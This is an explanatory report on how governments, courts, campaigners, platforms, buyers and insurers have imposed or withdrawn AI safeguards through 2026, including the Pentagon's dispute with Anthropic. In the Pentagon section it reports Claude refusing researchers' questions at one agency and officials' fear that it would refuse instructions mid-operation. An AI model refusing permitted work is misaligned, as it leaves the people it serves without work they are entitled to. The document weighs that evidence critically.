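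The directive probably influenced other developers too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). President Trump's testing scheme was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to it, having just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight.

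The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 showed that it could get a frontier model withdrawn within hours. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a power should come from a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. It also argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow weakness would, if applied to every company, stop nearly all new releases.

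### Speed, legal force and reversibility

| | Privacy and online safety | Consumer protection | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Four weeks for ChatGPT in Italy; under three weeks for X's main changes to Grok | Often years after the conduct | About 90 minutes for Fable and Mythos |
| **Legal force** | Fines based on worldwide turnover, and sometimes a block on the service | Binding orders, with penalties for breaking them | Criminal and civil penalties |
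| **Who reversed an action** | A court annulled OpenAI's fine | The FTC set aside its order against Rytr | The Commerce Department withdrew the directive |

The fastest actions made a product unavailable before anyone had settled whether it broke the law. Developers lost users every day that ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy or Fable was unavailable everywhere, so they had a strong reason to negotiate. A fine announced almost 21 months after the original order put no such pressure on OpenAI, which could keep selling ChatGPT while it fought the case.

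The speed of these actions also made mistakes more harmful. The Garante published its reasons and a list of conditions, so OpenAI knew what it had to fix. Anthropic initially had to guess the Commerce Department's concern from what officials told it verbally, and its customers could not object before the models became unavailable.

Reversing a legal action does not always reverse its effects. A court in Rome annulled the 2024 fine against OpenAI, but not the 2023 order that had led the company to explain its use of data and offer an opt-out. The FTC's deletion orders may be the hardest to reverse in practice, because a company that has destroyed both a model and its training data cannot easily rebuild the model. Chip controls are the easiest to reverse. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule by announcing that it would not enforce it, and approved H200 sales without asking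 Congress.

The defence bill would change that, because a president cannot repeal a statute by issuing a new Commerce Department rule. The power used against Fable and Mythos remains much less settled. Lutnick has reserved the right to use it again, and Anthropic would have no guaranteed hearing or appeal under his letter.

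## Changes that followed public pressure

Researchers and campaigners can embarrass a company, though they cannot fine it or take its product off the market. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of facial-analysis software from three companies. By August all three had released more accurate versions. This is the best-measured case of public pressure on AI companies, because researchers tested the products before and after.

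### Gender Shades

The audit covered software that labels faces as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, each sold a version to programmers. Lighter-skinned men dominated the usual test photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own set from pictures of members of parliament, of whom about 46% had darker skin and 45% were women. In tests in May 2017, all three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

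Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper in December 2017 without the company names, then published the names two months later. Naming several competitors at once gave each company a reason to worry that the others would fix the problem first.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

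| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

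There is strong evidence that Gender Shades influenced IBM and Microsoft. Both companies mentioned the paper when they announced their updates, and IBM released its new version 66 days after the researchers contacted it.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because nobody tested them in 2017, so their improvement is unknown. But Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as the three companies that were tested then. IBM, which improved least of the three on darker-skinned women, cut its error rate for them by 17.7 points. To match that, Amazon would have had to start at an error rate of about 49%, roughly what random guessing would produce. Kairos is also a poor comparison because its chief executive responded publicly to the audit.

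The improvement was also narrow, because a product could do well on these photographs and badly on others. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Guessing a person's gender is also a different task from identifying the person. A US government study in 2019 tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

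IBM tried to fix the problem by building a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs, but this raised a privacy issue because the people pictured had never agreed to be included. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove tools that infer sensitive attributes, including the gender classifier the audit had tested.

### The 2020 halts on police use

Civil rights groups objected more broadly, since more accurate facial recognition also makes surveillance easier. In 2018, according to Privacy SOS, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and more than forty other groups asked Amazon to stop selling its software, Rekognition, to police and other government agencies. Amazon kept selling it to police for two more years.

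In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing its use. The protests best explain the timing, because the audit and the campaign against Rekognition were already two years old. The campaign probably influenced what the companies gave up, since activists had a specific demand ready when the companies needed to respond. IBM's announcement also made it harder for the other two to do nothing.

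In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules, but Congress passed none. In May 2021, shortly before the halt was due to expire, 40 groups wrote to Jeff Bezos and his successor, Andy Jassy, to demand a permanent ban, according to MIT Technology Review's *We could see federal regulation on face recognition* (2021). Eight days later, news broke that Amazon was extending the halt "until further notice". Amazon gave no reason, according to Common Dreams (2021), and the approaching deadline would have forced a decision anyway.

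Amazon's halt on police use of Rekognition was still in place in 2026, but it was narrower than the announcement suggested. The May 2026 terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations but allow its use to find missing persons. Archived copies of the terms indicate that Amazon added the reference to criminal investigations roughly two weeks after announcing the halt, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*.

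The limits of Amazon's halt became a public issue in January 2024, when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find images containing items such as weapons and explosives. Amazon replied that this did not breach the halt because many of the software's functions do not involve faces. The FBI would not tell Computer Weekly whether it could use the functions that involve faces.

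Microsoft's ban also remains in force, and its *Transparency note* requires customers to confirm that its face service won't be used by or for an American police department. IBM, however, signed a contract in 2023 to develop a national biometrics database for Britain's Home Office, which police and immigration officials use (Wilding, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). IBM told reporters that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment" (WRAL TechWire, *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK*, 2023). That may be literally true, because IBM had promised to stop offering "general purpose" products, but few readers of its 2020 letter would have expected the contract.

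The halts changed what three companies sold, but police departments could still buy facial recognition from other suppliers. New York's police ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025 using products from DataWorks and Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

Campaigns against particular police forces have had some success. Milwaukee's police had negotiated access to facial recognition from the company Biometrica in exchange for 2.5 million mugshots, but dropped the technology after residents and the city council opposed it. Kilmer (2026), in *Sheriff Plans to Acquire Facial Recognition Technology*, reports that the county sheriff then signed an agreement of intent with the same company. Because the deal would cost the county nothing, it did not need the county board's approval.

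### Employees and the press

OpenAI yielded much faster to pressure over its treatment of departing staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Less than a week after the report, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual.

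Altman also said that OpenAI had already started to revise its exit paperwork. That revision, if it had begun, would explain better terms for future leavers but not a general release for people who had already signed, so the press reports very likely caused the release. Former staff could then talk about safety problems without risking their equity, although other confidentiality duties still applied.

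In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked all advanced AI companies to:

- end agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
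- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels have failed.

SB 53 later met part of these demands by giving whistleblower protections to some safety staff in California. The letter may have helped, but SB 1047 already contained such protections when the letter appeared.

Staff can also influence a company's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew the second donation amid strong objections from employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

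In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI paused some training the following month, but the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's possible "Critical" rating explain the pause much better than the letter does.

### Open letters judged by their results

The best-known open letter on AI had little direct effect. In the letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

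No major developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter.

The letter also called for policies such as tracking large amounts of computing power, watermarking and independent audits. Some of these appeared in President Biden's executive order seven months later. The letter drew much attention to the subject, but researchers were already recommending similar policies, so it is unclear how much the letter influenced the order.

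| Campaign | Target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades, 2018 | Three named companies | Fix errors on women and darker-skinned people | All three improved within seven months |
| Civil rights groups' letter, 2018 | Amazon | Stop selling Rekognition to government agencies | A partial halt after two years |
| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI laboratories | Stop training the largest models for six months | No announced pause |
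| Reporting on exit terms, 2024 | OpenAI | No formal demand, but an obvious remedy | Most former staff released within a week |
| Right to warn, 2024 | All advanced AI companies | Four protections for staff | Partly covered by California law in 2025 |

Campaigns that made a narrow demand of a named company did better, partly because outsiders could easily see whether the company had complied. When a demand is addressed to every company, each can wait for the others to act first.

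An important rival explanation is that companies accepted the demands that were easier to meet. Fixing the gender classifiers made them better products, and OpenAI gave up little by releasing former staff. A six-month pause in training would have been far more expensive, and the demand might have failed even if it had been addressed to OpenAI alone. The campaign against Rekognition also had a named target and a fairly narrow demand, but Amazon resisted until the protests of 2020. The table probably overstates the success of narrow campaigns, because small campaigns that achieved nothing are easy to overlook.

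### The 2026 midterms

By November 2026 AI was an election issue in the United States, mainly because of data centres, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

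Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI was probably not the main reason. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on President Trump, and its exit polls found that the economy was a major cause of his party's losses. Many voters who cared about data centres also had concerns other than AI itself. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, while only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry.

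Two political groups spent heavily on opposite sides of AI regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action came from Anthropic. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided.

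Leading the Future's higher success rate is not good evidence that its spending affected the results, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Its biggest direct contest with Public First was a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

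A winning candidate may also disappoint the group that paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulation.

### Measures adopted and promises made

The clearest measures adopted at the election were local restrictions on data centres. Voters approved at least 40, although published totals differ because some counts were incomplete. In Ohio, which had the most, the city of Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Piqua's voters banned data centres altogether and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. Projects with permits or already under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

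These restrictions are binding and can protect residents from noise, pollution and pressure on water supplies. They have little direct effect on the safety of AI systems, because they do not require a developer to test a model or control its use, and a company refused permission to build in Piqua can train the same model elsewhere.

Politicians and companies have promised further changes. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium on data centres. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised one too. An industry group responded to the votes with a voluntary pledge on transparency and the use of local power and water. In Texas, the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, had announced before the election that the state would stop issuing permits. The advocacy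 group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system.

In Congress, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and incoming committee leaders have promised investigations. Lau and colleagues also report that Lori Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. These efforts had not produced a new federal safeguard by early December.

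Democrats will find it easier to hold investigations than to pass laws. A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. President Trump could also veto a bill. State legislatures may move faster, since Democrats gained full control of six more states and can pass AI laws there without Republican votes.

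## Rules set by cloud platforms, app stores, buyers and insurers

A company that controls access to customers can impose a safeguard without waiting for a legislature. Developers who want to reach Android users must accept Google's rules, and a start-up that rents a model through Microsoft's cloud gets Microsoft's filters too. These companies impose safeguards through contract terms, default settings and refusal of service, mostly to guard against risks that could cost them money. A big enough customer can use the same power to get a safeguard removed, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic in 2026.

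### Cloud platforms

In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new Azure customers tools that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph. Existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition and explain how they would use it. Businesses whose products relied on Azure's emotion detection had to drop the feature or find another supplier. Microsoft acted more than two years before the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace took effect, but it may have expected restrictions because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.

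Default settings affect more customers, because many never change them. Microsoft's filters for OpenAI models on Azure grade prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default they block anything of medium severity or above, and customers need Microsoft's approval to switch them off. For Gemini 2.5 in 2025, Google left the adjustable filters off by default but kept a fixed block on child sexual abuse material.

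The main cloud providers also publish acceptable use policies, but they rarely announce cutting off a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some storage and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft employees had protested. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and pressure from the press and staff led the company to enforce them. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

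In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. This did not remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which rested on a different order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

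### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software locates chips using data from the servers and the time that signals take to travel. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal goes from a server in Singapore to a chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China.

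Nvidia will also inspect some chips in person after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers that don't comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, which would seriously threaten a company whose whole business is renting out chips.

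A location check doesn't reveal who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could still rent one in Malaysia that passes the check. Nvidia has reportedly addressed this with a separate sales condition. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* relays a *Financial Times* report that since the summer, foreign clouds signing new agreements must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia's sales staff gave customers this condition verbally, so outsiders can't check its wording or tell whether Nvidia makes exceptions.

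Government pressure explains the timing of the November requirement better than a change in Nvidia's views. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang was about to face questions from Congress, and the Commerce Department had just issued its own rule on remote access. Lau and colleagues also describe Nvidia seeking Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers before his testimony. The 51% condition came months before that rule, but Washington was already scrutinising how restricted chips reached Chinese companies. In both cases Nvidia was helping to enforce export law, so the connection between its rules and AI safety is as uncertain as the law's.

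### App stores

Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results without leaving the app. Developers must also prevent their apps from producing material that the store bans, such as sexual images of children. The reporting button is a small but definite change that Google can easily check for, but it is much harder to check whether developers act on the reports.

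In November 2025, Apple added a rule to its privacy guidelines that requires apps to disclose when they share personal data with an outside AI service and to get the user's explicit permission first. Apple reviews apps and updates before publishing them, so it can reject any that lack a permission screen. The rule protects users who read the screen, but it doesn't limit what the AI service does with their data once they agree.

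Apple and Google both had rules against sexual content in their app stores when they approved "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Outsiders prompted the best-known removals. In April 2024 Apple removed three such apps after the news site 404 Media sent it the links. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Apple removed 28 after the group and CNBC contacted it, and Google suspended several.

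The group estimated that these apps had earned $117 million. The stores usually take a share of what users pay, so they had a financial reason not to check the apps closely, although the sums are tiny for Apple and Google and the embarrassment probably mattered more to them. The stores were more lenient with a larger company. That same month, three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok over sexualised images, and both apps stayed available.

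### Corporate buyers

Before signing a contract, a large company often sends its supplier a security questionnaire. In July 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a list of 243 controls for AI systems with a matching questionnaire. A supplier that has no procedure for controlling who can retrain a model, for example, has to create one, admit the gap or give a false answer. The buyer seldom checks the answers, so a false one may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

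Certification replaces some of these answers with an outside audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, and review its own performance. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The standard covers how a company is managed and doesn't set a minimum standard for its models, so two certified companies could release models with very different safeguards.

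The evidence on adoption is weak. A-LIGN, which sells AI audits, reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of the organisations it surveyed planned to get an AI audit or certificate. Its respondents are probably more interested in compliance than most companies are, and many such plans are never carried out. A count of valid certificates would be better evidence, though it would not show what the certified companies had changed.

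There is better evidence that buyers changed how AI companies use data. Until March 2023, OpenAI could train its models on data that businesses sent through its programming interface unless they opted out. After criticism from developers, it changed the default so that businesses had to opt in. That May, Samsung restricted employees' use of chatbots because engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train on those customers' data. People using the ordinary version still had to opt out. Businesses got the stronger protection because they could take valuable contracts elsewhere.

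### US federal purchasing

The federal government buys enough software to influence what suppliers offer, and both recent administrations have used that power:

| Date | Rule | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March and September 2024 | Biden's budget office issues memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Agencies must test AI that affects people's rights or safety, and write contracts that support this |
| April 2025 | Trump's budget office replaces them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI; suppliers need consent to train commercial models on non-public government data |
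| December 2025 | Trump's budget office issues M-26-04 | Contracts for language models must include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues an AI strategy | Military AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" |

The second row shows more continuity than one would expect after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Testing before use, impact assessments and monitoring all survived in some form, perhaps because agencies need working software whoever is president. But these duties fall mainly on the agency and can be waived. By contrast, the January strategy stopped suppliers from adding their own limits.

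### Insurers

Insurers can make a safeguard a condition of cover, as they do with sprinklers in a warehouse, or decline to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy. An exclusion leaves customers to pay for accidents themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful, though it doesn't require anyone to make AI safer.

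Some specialist firms sell the missing cover and test the product before insuring it. Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It measures a model's performance at the start and may pay if that performance later falls far enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its insurance to a standard that includes repeated attempts to break the system. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, announced that it had taken out one of that company's policies. This is evidence that a developer accepted outside testing to get insurance, but not that the insurer made it fix anything.

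Insurers are poorly placed to cover the largest risks because the losses would happen at the same time. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a loss every year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and set its prices accordingly. If all 10,000 customers rely on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the insurer will probably have no claims for decades and then 10,000 at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that he thought insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

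### The Pentagon and Claude

The Pentagon had used Claude under limits it later called unacceptable, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

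On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal supply chain risk designations under two laws followed within days.

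Anthropic based its case partly on what Claude could do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the military switch to another supplier. He was not refusing military work in general, and pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to deploy models on classified government networks. Anthropic added that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no role in operational decisions.

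The Pentagon argued mainly that the law already limits the military and that a private supplier should not add a veto. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

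The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound because, according to the California court, the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. Anthropic's statement is also weaker than it sounds, because Amodei had confirmed before the ban that the company did not object to the operation.

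Two courts reached opposite results on much the same facts. The table draws on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the California order.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
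| **Winner** | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| **Law behind the ban** | Covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Covers "any person" who might manipulate a product |
| **Reading of that law** | Anthropic is not a saboteur | Training limits into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive |
| **Free speech** | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |
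| **Effect** | Blocks Trump's order to agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The record supports the California court's doubt that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote that "we are very close here". An official who expected Anthropic to sabotage its software is unlikely to have written that. Retaliation and pressure to accept a contract term are both more plausible motives.

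The appeals court also read the law so broadly that any developer could be a supply chain risk, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent. The September ruling stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), writing two days later in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

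Anthropic lost business because of the dispute, though the total is uncertain. Before the California court first blocked the ban in March, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude in its work for a federal agency, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it. In a forecast for a lawsuit, the company estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Investors were not deterred. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November.

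The Pentagon has not softened its position either. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complaining on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. His list of prohibited uses is longer than the two exceptions in the court record. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

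Anthropic's refusal preserved its terms, but those terms had never been a strong safeguard on their own. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or switch off a model it had delivered, so a prohibition worked only if the military respected it. Anthropic's only sanction was refusing to sell, and the Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban. In an internal memo, Amodei called that deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. He later apologised for an internal post. His objection may still have been sound, but OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

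The ban could also discourage other suppliers from setting limits. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse.

### Risks these rules leave out

Platforms, buyers and insurers act most readily on harms that hurt their own business. A leak of a customer's data leads to lost contracts, and a scandal over nudify apps damages the store that sold them. Discrimination is a partial exception. An employer that buys recruitment software may be liable for unfair decisions, so it has a reason to ask about bias, but a rejected applicant has no say in the contract.

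Catastrophic risk gets the least attention. A bank that licenses a model for customer service has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a virus, because the bank would suffer no more than anybody else. Chipmakers and cloud companies are better placed to act because they can withhold the computing power needed for large training runs. But they earn money from those runs. Google also develops its own frontier models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. These suppliers are unlikely to refuse service to a frontier developer over a danger to the public unless a law requires it.

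## Which safeguards lasted and which were withdrawn

Several of the best-known AI safeguards did not last. Since January 2025, President Trump has revoked the main federal order on AI safety, Colorado has replaced its AI law before the law took effect, and the EU has postponed some of its strictest AI rules. Anthropic and Google have each dropped a prominent promise.

### Fourteen safeguards in December 2026

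| Safeguard | Source | Start | Status in December 2026 | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies, at the Biden administration's request | July 2023 | Never withdrawn, but nobody monitors them | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | President Trump |
| Pledge to pause | Anthropic | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic |
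| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | December 2023 | In force, but looser since April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Pledge not to build weapons | Google | June 2018 | Dropped in February 2025 | Google |
| Colorado AI Act | Colorado's legislature | Due February 2026, then June 2026 | Replaced by a narrower law in May 2026 | Colorado's legislature |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | January 2026 | In force | Nobody |
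| RAISE Act | New York's legislature | Due January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect | The governor and legislature, before it started |
| Duties on general-purpose models | EU | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Nobody |
| Duties on high-risk systems | EU | Due August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | EU |
| Chip export controls | US Commerce Department | October 2022 | In force, after repeated tightening and loosening | The Biden and Trump administrations |
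| US safety institute | Biden administration | November 2023 | Operating under its third name | Trump administration |
| UK safety institute | British government | November 2023 | Operating under a new name | British government |
| Ban on open-ended chat for minors | Character.AI | November 2025 | Apparently in place, but the bankrupt company is for sale | Nobody so far |

The percentage of these safeguards that survived would mean little, because they are well-known cases, not a random sample, and a famous rollback is more likely to be included than a quiet one. The safeguards also differ in age. Google's pledge had lasted more than six years when the company dropped it, while SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months.

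The last column shows that every change to a safeguard came from whoever made it or from a successor in the same office. No court struck down any of the fourteen safeguards, although a federal judge froze Colorado's law.

Google made its weapons pledge after thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also promised not to build surveillance tools that violated international norms. When it removed both promises, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. Among Google's competitors, OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Five months after Google removed the promises, the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

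OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, but the 2025 version lets the company reduce its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger under the framework.

The British and American institutes lost some of their work on present harm. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, it said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus reports. The American institute's new remit that June included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is closer to trade policy than to model testing. Both institutes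 continued to test models for catastrophic risks.

### Biden's executive order

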